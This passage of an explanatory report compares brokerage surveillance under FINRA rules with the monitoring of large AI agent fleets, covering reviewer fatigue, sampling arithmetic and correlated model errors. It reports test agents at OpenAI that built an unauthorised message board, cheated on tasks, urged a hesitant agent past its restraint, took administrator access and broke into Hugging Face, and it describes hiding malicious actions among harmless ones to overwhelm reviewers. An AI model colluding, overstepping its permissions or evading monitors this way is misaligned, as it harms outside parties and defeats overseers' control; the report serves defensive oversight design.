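| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In this model, referring every action to the reviewer is less safe than letting the guard approve some itself, because harmless referrals use up attention needed for dangerous ones. Turan emphasises the choice of threshold, but judging from the table, capacity seems to matter more. At a capacity of 10, the best threshold lowers the share of dangerous actions that get through from 69% to 56%. Raising capacity to 50 lowers it to 22%.

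An attacker could exploit a reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In a simulation with a capacity of 25, the guard referred 88% of routine actions to the reviewer. When the attacker added 50 harmless actions, the malicious one had a 40% chance of approval. When the guard referred only 26% of routine actions, the attack failed until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions. With 250, it succeeded about 80% of the time, which matched its highest success rate against the stricter guard.

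Turan did not test the model on people. The benefit of referring fewer actions follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way, and Turan presents it as a reason to run a human study. Real reviewers also make mistakes when they are fresh, and they may recover after a break, which the formula doesn't account for. The labels are also disputable. Three language-model personas classified the same actions and agreed moderately, with a kappa of 0.52 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The cautious persona labeled 45 actions safe and the pragmatic one 87. Some of the actions labeled dangerous that get through may therefore be ones a sensible person would have allowed.

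Reviewers may miss violations because they are rare, as well as because of fatigue. Visual search studies have found that people are more likely to miss a target when targets seldom appear. Rarity may have contributed to the testers' poor results in Anthropic's experiment, where each session contained only one dangerous command, but the experiment did not isolate its effect. If rarity does matter, a rule that produces thousands of false alarms would waste reviewers' time and also make them less likely to recognise a real violation.

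*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* describes how experienced developers cope with too much to review, based on interviews in July and August 2025 with 17 who used coding agents at work. The developers rarely watched an agent while it ran, and mainly reviewed what it had produced. Many treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, or accepted code because it passed its tests. They skimmed summaries and lists of changes, and tended to trust the agent in programming languages or libraries they didn't know. When they asked an agent to fix something, they had to review the code again in case it had changed other parts.

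Developers also reviewed code more carefully when the stakes were higher. One read every line of code intended for serious use, while others let agents "run wild" on prototypes. This is informal risk-based review, but nobody has written down the criteria or measured what the shortcuts miss. Citigroup's compliance staff also used a shortcut when they checked the company names on a report, which is efficient only if the report contains the right trades.

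The interviews can't show how many errors got past these developers. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and most gave their agents small tasks. Passi was also one of the researchers, so the study is not independent of *The Oversight Fallacy*. Agents have become much more capable since mid-2025, and reviewers may now face longer, more complex work.

### How far the enforcement cases can be generalised

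Settled cases show how surveillance fails, but not how often it does. InvestmentNews' *LPL's $7.5M e-mail fine just latest in Finra crackdown* counted nine other settlements in the first months of 2013 that were wholly or largely about email, with fines totalling $1.65 million. The number of settlements depends on how many firms FINRA examined and which cases it pursued, so if it doubled the next year, the cause could be more careless firms or closer scrutiny by FINRA.

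The cases probably also misrepresent how long failures last. Regulators may never learn of a fault that a firm repairs within a week, but examiners have many chances to find one that lasts seven years. InvestmentNews described a settlement in which five brokerage firms owned by ING had failed to keep and review emails for periods ranging from two months to more than six years. The longest failures may also be missing from the cases because nobody has found them yet.

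Firms that haven't been penalized aren't a clean comparison group, because some may have excellent systems while others may have an undiscovered fault like JPMorgan's. Until 2021, JPMorgan's surveillance of the exchange would have looked sound to anyone who hadn't compared it with the exchange's own data. To estimate how common such faults are, a regulator would have to pick firms at random and test whether a known set of records passed through each firm's system.

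The numbers of unreviewed items are also a poor measure of harm. The SEC did not have to prove that anyone at Citigroup had traded on inside information, because firms must have and enforce surveillance procedures whether or not misconduct occurs. Nobody knows how many violations were among LPL's 28 million emails, or how many its reviewers would have recognised.

### Checks that would expose a failure in an agent fleet

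Citigroup and JPMorgan could have discovered that records were missing by comparing the number of records sent to surveillance with the number received. A company can check its AI agents the same way. If its payment system, email server and databases handled 50,000 agent actions yesterday, its monitoring software should have received 50,000 records. The company should check every data source, including those people trust, and compare the counts for each agent, system and type of action, because a small gap in the total can hide a complete gap in one category. At Citigroup, a count by product would have shown that surveillance was receiving no share trades from desks that were making many thousands.

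Counting won't catch a rule that receives complete data but doesn't process it. To find such a rule, the company can send a harmless test action through each system and confirm that it produces the expected alert. It should repeat the test after every repair and every change to the agents, the rules or the connections between them. At Citigroup, the compliance team accepted that the report was fixed. A better procedure would have required the analyst who found the fault to keep the case open until they saw a trade from the missing system in the report.

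New agents need attention because a company can add agents faster than it expands its monitoring, as LPL did with its brokers. The company could withhold an agent's login details until the monitoring software has received a test action from it. An agent that someone set up without telling the monitoring team would then be unable to act.

To detect a backlog, managers need to know how many alerts arrive each day, how many of them reviewers close, how old the oldest unread alert is, and how long reviewers spend on each one. They should track these figures separately for high-risk alerts, because an average wait of one day could include a suspicious payment that has waited ten days. Managers should investigate a sudden fall in alerts as carefully as a rise. The agents may have improved, but a feed may also have failed or someone may have loosened a rule.

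Someone must also have the authority to act on the figures. For example, the company could stop agents from making payments whenever a high-risk alert has waited more than four hours. This would work much like the caps on reviewers' workload that Reid and colleagues propose, and would give managers who need the payments a reason to hire enough reviewers.

Before removing a rule that produces many false alarms, the company should run the remaining rules on violations it has already found and count how many they would miss. Raymond James could have done this each time it dropped a phrase. A phrase that has never caught a violation may be safe to remove, but a rule against a rare and serious harm could also have caught none.

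When the company finds a fault, it should run the corrected rules over its stored logs to see what it missed. This is easier for agents than for brokers' emails if the logs are complete and the company has kept them long enough. But if a rule that should have raised 50 alerts a day failed for 60 days, rerunning it would add 3,000 alerts at once, nearly four days' work for the ten reviewers in the example. They are already falling behind, so the company would need to bring in extra people or pause some of its agents until the reviewers had finished.

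## Do shared errors and sheer volume defeat sampling?

The earlier detection arithmetic was based on the assumption that bad actions occur independently. That is a reasonable starting point for brokers who each make their own mistakes, but it is doubtful for 1,000 agents running on one model, because one flaw can cause the same mistake in all of them at about the same time.

### Why copies of one model fail together

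Copies of a model share the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds to an input, so two copies that receive the same misleading invoice are likely to misread it in the same way. A company usually also gives its agents the same written instructions, tools and data. If the supplier database contains a wrong account number, every agent that consults it may pay the wrong account, however good the model is. An update can also change every agent overnight.

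*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) treats a bad update, or an attack that works on every copy, as a common shock. In its mathematical model, adding agents does not dilute such a shock. Giving each agent a different AI model doesn't entirely remove the common risk either if the agents react to one another and the strength of their reactions changes with conditions.

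Agents can also pass errors to each other. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak of a system in which one agent planned the work, another carried it out and a third criticised it. A flawed plan was the best single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received.

Brokers' misconduct can be correlated too. A sales target may push a whole branch to oversell the same fund, and new staff may copy what their colleagues get away with. At J.P. Morgan, for example, senior supervisors used unapproved messaging channels alongside their staff. But a bad habit takes time to spread through an office, and some people refuse to join in, whereas a faulty update immediately affects every agent that receives it.

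### What correlation does to a sample

Statisticians measure the information lost to correlation with the design effect:

1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

Here *m* is the number of sampled items in each cluster, such as one agent's working session, and *r* is the correlation between items in the same cluster. An *r* of 0 means that one bad action is no evidence about the rest of the session, and an *r* of 1 means that the actions in a session are either all good or all bad. Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the number of independent items that would be equally informative.

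If a reviewer reads 100 actions from each of ten sessions and *r* is 0.5, the design effect is 50.5, so her 1,000 actions give her about as much information as 20 independent ones. Reading 1,000 actions from each session would hardly help, because the 10,000 actions would still be equivalent to about 20 independent ones. She would learn much more by reading a few actions from each of several hundred sessions, though she might then miss an unsafe procedure that is visible only across many steps.

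Correlation between errors does not make a random sample worse at finding faults in a log that already exists. If the reviewer samples at random from the whole day's log, her chance of including a bad action depends on how many there are. That chance is the same for 500 unrelated slips as for one mistake repeated 500 times.

If errors arrive in bursts, any conclusion about the next day is less reliable. The earlier advice to pool clean days relied on the process staying the same, but twenty clean days may mean only that nothing has yet set off a burst.

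### A fleet of 1,000 agents

Suppose 1,000 agents each take 500 actions a day, or 500,000 in total. A 1% random sample is 5,000 actions. Reviewing them at three minutes each takes 250 hours, or about 32 people working an eight-hour day. Suppose also that reviewers recognise every bad action they read.

A fault that affects 0.1% of actions produces 500 bad ones a day, and the sample will contain about five of them. The chance that it contains none is under 1%. If the company reviews the sample at the end of the day, it will almost certainly find the fault, but only after about 500 bad actions.

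When errors share a cause, reviewers who understand one example can search the log for the others, and a single change to the instructions may fix every copy of the agent. The company still needs to test the change, since a bad one would also reach every copy.

A fault that affects one action in 100,000 is much harder to find. It produces five bad actions a day, and each day's sample has about a 5% chance of including any of them. The company would need about 14 days of sampling for an even chance of seeing one, and by then the fault would have produced about 70.

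A shared fault can also stay dormant for months until something triggers it. For example, the agents may handle ordinary invoices well but obey a hidden instruction in a new kind of fraudulent invoice. Samples would show no errors until a criminal sent that invoice to all 1,000 agents. Each agent acts about once a minute during an eight-hour day, so all of them could pay it within minutes. The next review would sample about ten of the 1,000 payments and almost certainly expose the fraud, but the money would already be gone.

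Volume alone therefore doesn't defeat sampling. A 1% sample of a large fleet works well for finding common faults and measuring how often they occur, but it gives little protection against a rare fault that does serious harm each time, or one that causes harm before the company reviews the sample.

### Evidence that different models share errors

Most research on shared errors compares different models, and it finds more overlap than their separate makers would suggest. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used answers from two public leaderboards, which rank models on common tests. On one, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. On the other, with 349 models,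 the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

Models from the same company tended to share more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Using a different measure, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. They compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers. Two highly accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so Goel and colleagues subtracted the agreement that accuracy alone would produce.

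The two studies are not fully independent, because both used the same Hugging Face leaderboard. Multiple-choice tests are also a long way from an agent's work. Later papers extend the finding to other tasks, though mostly still in tests or simulations:

- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.
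- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of three older models on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.
- *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) put models into simulated financial markets. Two highly capable models from different companies behaved more alike than two weak models from the same company.
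- *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, in which coding agents wrote 48 programs to one specification. Many of the programs failed on the same inputs.

The coding experiment repeated one that Knight and Leveson ran with human programmers. The programmers worked independently, but their programs also failed together more often than chance would predict. People with similar training find the same problems hard. Shared error is therefore not unique to AI, though the forecasting results suggest it can be considerably stronger among models.

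It is less clear how much a company gains by buying models from several providers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared models that judged other models' answers. The errors of leading models from different providers had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check product labels, found a bigger difference, with correlations of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers may overstate diversity and recommends measuring how the models behave.

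Copies of one model should be at least as similar, but a fleet's agents work on different items, which should make their errors less correlated. The closest evidence is from *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), in which models each rated the same item ten times. A model's ten ratings were equivalent to between one and two independent ratings, which implies a correlation *r* of roughly 0.5 to 0.9. More ratings would barely have helped, because the equivalent number of independent ratings cannot exceed 1/*r*. For the most correlated model, going from ten ratings to twenty raised that number from 1.116 to 1.123.

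None of these figures can be used directly in the design effect for a company's payment agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) accepts that agents that share a base model or tools may fail together, but describes the evidence from deployed systems as limited.

### What shared errors mean for AI reviewers

An AI reviewer can check far more actions than a person, but it is least useful where it makes the same mistakes as the agent. Kim and colleagues had models judge other models' answers without an answer key. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is judging will mark that mistake as correct.

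Goel and colleagues found a similar bias after allowing for accuracy. In one example, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers to be right, and 67% of a Llama model's. But on the multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model got 51% right and the small Qwen model 41%.

Shared errors could greatly increase the number of mistakes a reviewer misses. Suppose agents complete 1,000 tasks and get 50 wrong, and an AI reviewer gives the wrong verdict on 100 of the 1,000. The reviewer would miss about five of the 50 bad tasks if its errors were unrelated to the agents', but about 32 if the correlation were 0.42, the correlation found between the leading judges.

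A less accurate reviewer might catch more of the bad tasks. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found a correlation of only 0.07 between the leading judges and judges built on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Suppose such a reviewer is wrong on 200 of the 1,000 tasks. It would miss about 16 of the 50 bad ones, half as many as the more accurate reviewer. But it would also wrongly flag about 184 good tasks, compared with 68 for the more accurate reviewer, and people would have to deal with those alerts. These figures are illustrative because the correlations come from models comparing pairs of answers, not from a reviewer checking an agent's work.

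Adding AI reviewers gives less protection than adding the same number of independent reviewers would. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families and estimated that they were worth about two independent votes. The panel was not meaningfully better than its best member. *SynthAVE* estimated that 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth about 2.6 independent votes, although its panel outperformed every single judge. On the Colombian legal questions, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

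A company that relies on the average correlation between its reviewers can also underestimate how often they all fail at once. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all 15 leading language models were wrong on 3.3% of the questions in a mixed test. A standard statistical model based on their average correlation predicted 0.11%, about a thirtieth as many.

An AI reviewer is still useful for errors that it recognises reliably. The company should choose one by testing how many of the company's agents' mistakes it catches, because a reviewer can be accurate in general, or come from a different vendor from the agents, and miss many of them. People should then sample the actions that the agents and the reviewer both treated as correct, because their shared mistakes will be among those.

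### How many audits find a problem

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose a different use of sampling. They worry that researchers at AI companies are losing track of what their coding agents produce. Independent auditors would select pieces of research and question the people responsible, much as examiners question a student about a thesis. Those people would have to explain the work without AI help. If they failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until they had fixed the problem.

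The table shows how many audits are needed to find at least one failure.

| Share of work that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Bodkin and colleagues state that the figures assume random selection and independent failures. Suppose auditors save time by choosing four teams and auditing 17 pieces of work among them, and each team's work either all passes or all fails. The 17 audits are then worth only four. With a 25% failure rate, the chance of finding a failure drops from 99% to about 68%. Auditors can reduce the problem by spreading their choices across many teams, and Bodkin and colleagues recommend random or stratified selection for some of the audits. (Stratified selection takes a set number from each group.)

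The failure rates in the table are also very high by the standards of a payment system. At a rate of 0.1%, it would take about 4,600 audits to have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. The proposal suits its purpose, which is to detect widespread loss of understanding. When failures are rare, Bodkin and colleagues would rely more on warning signs to choose what to audit.

### Agents that acted together at OpenAI

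In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had given the agents separate cybersecurity tasks and intended to keep them isolated. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board they had improvised in a shared software store. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. METR estimated that about 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model.

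The agents shared a problem as well as a model. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. Many agents looked for ways to cheat on tasks that may have been impossible. The board then let them divide the work and reuse one another's discoveries. Before the attack, 533 agents had been active there for at least four hours, and over 90% of them soon took part.

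Messages between agents also weakened individual agents' restraint. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because it thought an action was unauthorised, then went ahead after another agent told it to. Some agents refused, so even copies of one model didn't all behave alike. A reviewer who happened to read one of the refusals might have been falsely reassured.

A random sample of transcripts could have exposed the board. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 30,000, about 4% of them used the board, and a random sample of 100 transcripts would have had a 98% chance of including at least one from those agents. But a few hours after the first message, when only about 50 agents had joined, a sample of the same size would have had about a 15% chance.

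Reading the sample would have been harder than drawing it. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person more than 50 hours to read. METR therefore relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the public OpenAI model that accounted for most of the remaining 5% of participants. METR found that these reviewers made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. It saw no clear case of a reviewer lying but was not confident that it would have noticed one. It also thought the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without the AI reviewers.

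OpenAI had warnings before the attack. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and responders traced the activity to an evaluation that was using the software store as a message board. According to OpenAI's technical report, on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this among several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI's security monitoring prompted the investigation that uncovered the attack only on July 19, six days after the intrusion into Hugging Face ended.

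OpenAI ran these tests with some of its usual safeguards switched off, and the tasks involved breaking into software, so we can't infer from the incident how often agents that pay invoices would act together. But it does show that a company can't assume its agents are independent just because it gave them separate tasks and computers.

### Sampling by version and task

A company can learn more from the same number of reviews by dividing the log into groups and sampling each one. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 agents run a new version of the model. A 1% sample would include only about 250 of their 25,000 daily actions. If all 250 were clean, up to 1.2% of the new version's actions could still be bad. If the company instead split the 5,000 reviews equally between the two versions and found no bad actions, the upper bound would be about 0.12% for each. To estimate the fleet's overall error rate, the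 company must weight each version's error rate by its share of the actions.

Tasks need the same treatment. If the fleet closes only 20 customer accounts a day, a 1% sample will include about one every five days, so the company might review them all. Within each group, reviewers should sample from different sessions, suppliers and times of day, because 100 actions from one long session may all reflect the same mistake.

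This kind of sampling works only for differences the company knows about. If the model's provider makes an unannounced change, the log will put two versions in one group. A new type of fraud won't have a group until someone recognises it.

### Staged release

The company could also give a new version to ten agents before the other 990. Those ten take 5,000 actions a day, so the 32 reviewers could read every action, although they would have no time left for the other agents. A fault in 0.1% of actions would produce about five bad actions on the first day instead of 500, and reviewers would read all five.

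Two days without a bad action would give 10,000 clean actions and an upper bound of about 0.03% on the rate of bad ones. At that rate, the full fleet could still take 150 bad actions a day. The company would therefore need to expand in steps and keep checking, with longer trials for agents that can do more harm.

A trial of ten agents also can't show what happens when 1,000 interact. Together, the OpenAI agents achieved things that METR thought a single agent of similar ability probably could not have. A staged release doesn't protect against an outside change that reaches every agent, such as a corrupted database or the new fraudulent invoice. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* recommends dividing the fleet into segments and using different models, which may limit how far such a failure spreads. Separate logins, databases and spending limits for each segment would help even if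 the models made similar mistakes.

### Delays before irreversible actions

A delay gives sampling time to work. If the company held all payments until reviewers had finished the next day's sample, it could cancel the 1,000 fraudulent payments after finding one of them. The correlation helps here, because finding one fraudulent payment gives the company reason to look for the rest.

The same delay would do little about the fault that occurs five times a day, because the sample would still miss it about 95% of the time and the company would release the payments on schedule. Such payments still need their own check before release.

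Many suppliers can wait a day for their money, but a customer in an online chat needs a prompt answer, and a delayed trade may be worthless. For urgent work, the company would have to rely on narrower permissions or a check at the moment of action.

### Automatic stops

An automatic stop can act within minutes if it checks for patterns across the fleet. If the agents together normally change two suppliers' bank details in ten minutes and suddenly change 50, the system could suspend all payments to recently changed accounts. A rule that checked one agent at a time might miss this, because each agent had made only one change.

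OpenAI has moved in this direction since July and eventually aims for fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. For the most severe alerts, it now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the burden of proof from June 27, when staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. But the example fleet would take about 31,000 actions in half an hour, so a company might want software to suspend the riskiest actions at once and let people decide about the rest.

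The switch that stops the agents has to be outside their control. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to some of its research systems, so a switch on those systems might not have worked. The company also has to accept some false stops, which could be expensive if each one halts 1,000 agents. It can limit the disruption by suspending only one type of action or one model version, and by testing what happens to unfinished work when the agents stop.

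### Measuring correlation in a real fleet

A company could begin by using its own daily samples to estimate how much errors cluster. In the example fleet, a fault rate of 0.1% means an average of five bad actions in each day's 5,000 reviews. If errors were independent, the daily count would usually stay between about one and nine, with a variance of five. Suppose the company instead finds many days with none and an occasional day with 40, for a variance of 100. That is about 20 times the variance expected from independent errors, a ratio called the design effect. The company therefore learns as much about future days from each day's 5,000 reviews as it would from 250 independent ones.

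The correlation behind that loss is only about 0.004. It would look negligible in the studies that compare pairs of models, but it matters here because each cluster contains 5,000 items. So companies can't dismiss shared errors just because two randomly chosen actions rarely go wrong together.

The company needs more than daily counts to find out why errors cluster. It could replay past tasks with known correct results, changing the model, the instructions or the data one at a time. If most of the shared errors remained under a different model but disappeared with corrected data, buying another model would waste money. The company could also send the same misleading email to every agent in an isolated copy of its systems and count how many acted on it, then repeat the test with the agents allowed to exchange messages.

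A company that uses AI reviewers should measure the share of the agents' actual mistakes that the reviewer also misses, with a separate figure for serious mistakes. If it uses several reviewers, it should also count how often they all miss the same mistake, because the average correlation between their errors can hide this.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* calls for audits of correlation across whole populations of models, as financial regulators monitor risks shared by many institutions. One company's tests would not reveal that its competitors' agents react to the same event in the same way. Someone would have to run the same tasks through many companies' agents and see each agent's individual answers, because two fleets with the same error rate may make different mistakes or the same ones.

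## Can closer review be aimed at risky agents as it is at risky brokers?

Brokerage firms review people and offices with a history of problems more closely because they assume that past misconduct predicts future misconduct. A company could do the same with AI agents if it knew whose record to keep and when that record stopped being informative.

### How scrutiny of a broker rises

Rule 3110.12 lists the factors a firm must consider when it writes its supervisory procedures. Most concern the business, such as its size and structure, the complexity and volume of what it sells, and the number of people at each location. The others are the disciplinary history of its staff and any red flags. FINRA says these factors may call for special procedures at some locations, or more frequent reviews. The rule doesn't specify how many complaints justify an extra visit, so two firms could reasonably treat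 the same broker differently.

The next step up is heightened supervision, a written plan for closer review of one person. FINRA's *Heightened Supervision* (Regulatory Notice 18-15, 2018) tells firms to consider it for people with a history of events such as disciplinary actions, criminal matters, customer complaints, arbitration claims or a dismissal for cause. A pattern of complaints may deserve attention even if they are unresolved. The firm must then decide whether its ordinary procedures are adequate for that person. If it never considers this and the broker gets into trouble again, FINRA will look closely at that omission when deciding whether to discipline the firm.

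The notice singled out people who are appealing a disciplinary finding and people whom the law disqualifies from the industry, for instance because of a felony conviction in the past ten years, while FINRA decides whether they may stay. In 2018 FINRA only encouraged firms to supervise these groups more closely, but rules it announced in March 2021 made heightened supervision compulsory for both, according to FINRA's *Protecting Investors from Misconduct*.

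In FINRA's experience, an effective plan has at least four parts. A suitably experienced principal enforces it, the broker receives training related to the earlier incidents, both acknowledge the plan in writing, and the firm periodically reviews whether it is working. Firms may add more frequent contact, more frequent office inspections, faster handling of complaints, or a supervisor who sits nearby. The plan should fit the problem, so if all the complaints against a broker concern one complicated product sold to retired people, the firm should examine those sales first.

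The notice recommends more frequent review of the broker's messages, particularly those to customers, but doesn't require the firm to read all of them. A firm could still choose to do so, which would make sense for a broker who had repeatedly misled customers by email but less sense for one who had traded without permission.

FINRA sets an end point only for interim plans, which last while the review or appeal is pending. For other plans, it sets no duration and no test the broker must pass. A firm that wants to end one must make its own case that the risk has fallen.

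### Measures aimed at whole firms

Two further rules apply to firms with a concentration of risky staff. The older, Rule 3170 (the Taping Rule), dates from 1998 and covers firms that employ many people from "disciplined firms", mainly brokerage firms that regulators have expelled or shut down over their sales practices. FINRA's *3170. Tape Recording of Registered Persons by Certain Firms* counts registered staff who worked at such a firm within the past three years, excluding those who spent 90 days or less there and have no disciplinary history of their own.

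A firm with five to nine registered staff becomes a taping firm if at least 40% of them have this background. The threshold is four people in a firm of ten to 19, and 20% in a larger one. So two people are enough in a firm of five, and four in any firm of eight to 20. Firms with fewer than five registered staff are exempt.

A taping firm has 60 days to start recording every telephone call between its registered staff and customers or potential customers. It must keep recording for three years, review the recordings and report to FINRA each quarter. The duty covers all registered staff, including those who have never worked at a disciplined firm. The rule doesn't specify what share of the recordings the firm must listen to, so even a taping firm may review only some of the calls it records.

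Closer review can also fail in the same ways as ordinary review. FX News Group's *FINRA fines Joseph Stone Capital for failing to comply with Taping Rule* reports that the firm became a taping firm in September 2021 and later agreed to pay a $35,000 fine because its taping procedures and its enforcement of them were deficient.

Under Rule 4111, in force since January 2022, FINRA calculates six figures for every firm each year. Five are rates of events per registered person, such as disciplinary findings, pending cases and dismissals. The sixth is the share of staff who came from expelled firms. FINRA sorts firms into seven size groups and sets thresholds for each group to pick out extreme cases. A firm moves to the next stage only if it reaches at least two thresholds, and pending matters alone are not enough.

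FINRA's staff then check whether the figures are misleading, for example because they count one dispute twice. If a firm is still under consideration, and this is its first time, it may dismiss staff to get below the thresholds. Otherwise it can argue its case to FINRA and, if it loses, request a hearing. FINRA's *4111. Restricted Firm Obligations* requires a firm that FINRA designates as "restricted" to put money or securities into a locked account, accept limits on its business, or both.

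FINRA's *Rule 4111 Frequently Asked Questions* gives an example of the dismissal option. Four of a firm's ten brokers have one disciplinary event each, so the firm's rate is 0.4, above the threshold of 0.2. The firm dismisses three of these four, and its rate falls to 0.1. FINRA still divides by ten because it counts everyone registered at the firm in the past year. The firm may not rehire the three for a year, and it can't lower its rate by hiring people with clean records. However, other firms may hire the dismissed brokers, so the firm's rate can fall without any reduction in the risk to investors as a whole.

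In 2019, 45 firms, about 1.3% of FINRA's members, exceeded the preliminary thresholds, according to FINRA's data. But *Despite Rule Change, Finra's BrokerCheck Tags No Restricted Firms* (Rozen, 2024) reports that nine months after FINRA began a process for publicly labelling restricted firms, a search of its public database found none with the label and only two taping firms. Lawyers for brokerage firms told Rozen that their clients had done all they could to stay below the thresholds, and some firms had dismissed brokers or changed whom they hired. A lawyer for investors blamed slow implementation by FINRA, which said the process was continuing. Either explanation could account for the lack of labelled firms, so we can't tell from it whether the rule protects anyone.

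### Whether a bad record predicts harm

The best-known evidence comes from two large studies. In *Do Investors Have Valuable Information About Brokers?* (2015), Qureshi and Sokobin, economists at FINRA, used brokers' disciplinary records, financial disclosures and employment histories to predict which of them would harm investors. The 20% of brokers with the highest predicted risk accounted for more than 55% of the harm, measured in dollars. The average broker in that group therefore did about five times as much harm as the average broker outside it.

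*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) followed US financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and they were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Roughly half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but other firms hired many of them. This rehiring is the weakness in Rule 4111's dismissal option.

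A misconduct record can help a firm decide which advisers to review first, but it is a poor reason to stop reviewing the others. If the 7% of advisers with a record offend at five times the average rate, they commit about 35% of new misconduct, and advisers with clean records commit the other 65%. Most advisers with a record also won't offend in a given year. If the average adviser had a 1% chance of doing so, an adviser with a record would have a 5% chance.

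Rankings of firms may also help predict harm. McCann, Qin and Yan report in *2024 Brokerage Firm Risk Rankings* that their earlier rankings, based on customer complaints, were "extremely useful" for identifying firms likely to harm investors later. They work for a consultancy that often gives expert evidence for investors, and complaints are an imperfect measure of harm.

None of this shows that closer supervision reduces harm. A firm could identify its most dangerous broker and still assign him a supervisor who misses his misconduct. A broker's past record also depends partly on how closely he was watched. If a firm reads all of one broker's emails and 5% of another's, the first will probably have the longer record even if they behave identically.

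The thresholds in Rules 3170 and 4111 are hard to use as a natural experiment. In principle, researchers could compare later complaints at firms just above and just below a threshold. Under Rule 3170, for example, four people from disciplined firms make a firm of 20 a taping firm, but not a firm of 21. However, the database contains only two taping firms, so there is almost nothing to compare. Firms also adjust their staffing to stay below the thresholds, so those just below may differ from those just above.

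### Whose record it is when the broker is an AI agent

A broker remains the same person when he changes desks, and his registration record follows him between firms. An AI agent lacks this continuity because its behaviour depends on its configuration, which consists of the model version, the instructions, the tools and data it can use, and anything it has stored from earlier work. A record used for review therefore belongs to a particular configuration, and the agent's name or number may mean very little.

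Suppose agent 417, one of 40 copies of an agent that pays suppliers, sends money to an unverified account. Copies tend to make correlated errors, so the company should review every agent with that configuration more closely until it knows the cause. A plan modelled on Notice 18-15 would watch only agent 417. The Taping Rule is the closer precedent, since it extends scrutiny to everyone at a firm because of the background of some.

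The company can often find out whether a fault is specific to agent 417 by giving the same invoice to 20 fresh copies in an isolated system. If most of them repeat the mistake, the fault is shared. If none do, the cause is more likely to be particular to agent 417, perhaps a misleading note it had saved. However, 20 correct attempts are still consistent with a shared fault that appears up to 14% of the time, so the company shouldn't rule one out on that evidence alone.

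A new model version may have fixed a fault in the agent's record, in which case reviewers who rely on that record would look in the wrong place. It may also have kept the fault or added others. A company can handle this better than a brokerage firm could, because it can store each past failure as a test and run the new version through all of them, while a firm can't put a broker back in the situation in which he misled a client.

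If the new version repeats 30 of 200 stored failures, the old record still applies to those kinds of work. If it repeats none, the old record has lost much of its value, although the developer may have fixed those particular examples but not the wider weakness. Either way, the new version has no history of ordinary work yet, and the company shouldn't treat that as a good record. As with FINRA's interim plans, it could review the new version more closely while the results come in. The Singapore proposal would widen an agent's autonomy as it proves reliable, but here an update would also remove some of that autonomy until the agent proved reliable again.

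Companies may also be tempted to clear a bad record by replacing the agent that has it. A firm that dismisses a broker loses his work, and FINRA bans it from rehiring him for 180 days under Rule 3170 or a year under Rule 4111. But a company can delete agent 417 and start an identical copy in seconds. If every change reset the record, a trivial edit to the agent's instructions could also clear it. It is safer to carry the record over to any later configuration until tests show that it no longer applies.

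### An escalation rule for a fleet

The earlier fleet has 1,000 agents, and its 32 reviewers read a 1% sample of 500,000 daily actions. Its 40 payment agents share one configuration and make 2,000 payments a day. Reviewers normally check 20 of these payments, which takes an hour at three minutes each. The figures below assume reviewers recognise every error they read.

Reviewing all 500,000 actions would take 25,000 hours a day, the work of more than 3,000 people. Full review is possible only if the company confines it to one configuration and one type of work, so the rule has to specify both.

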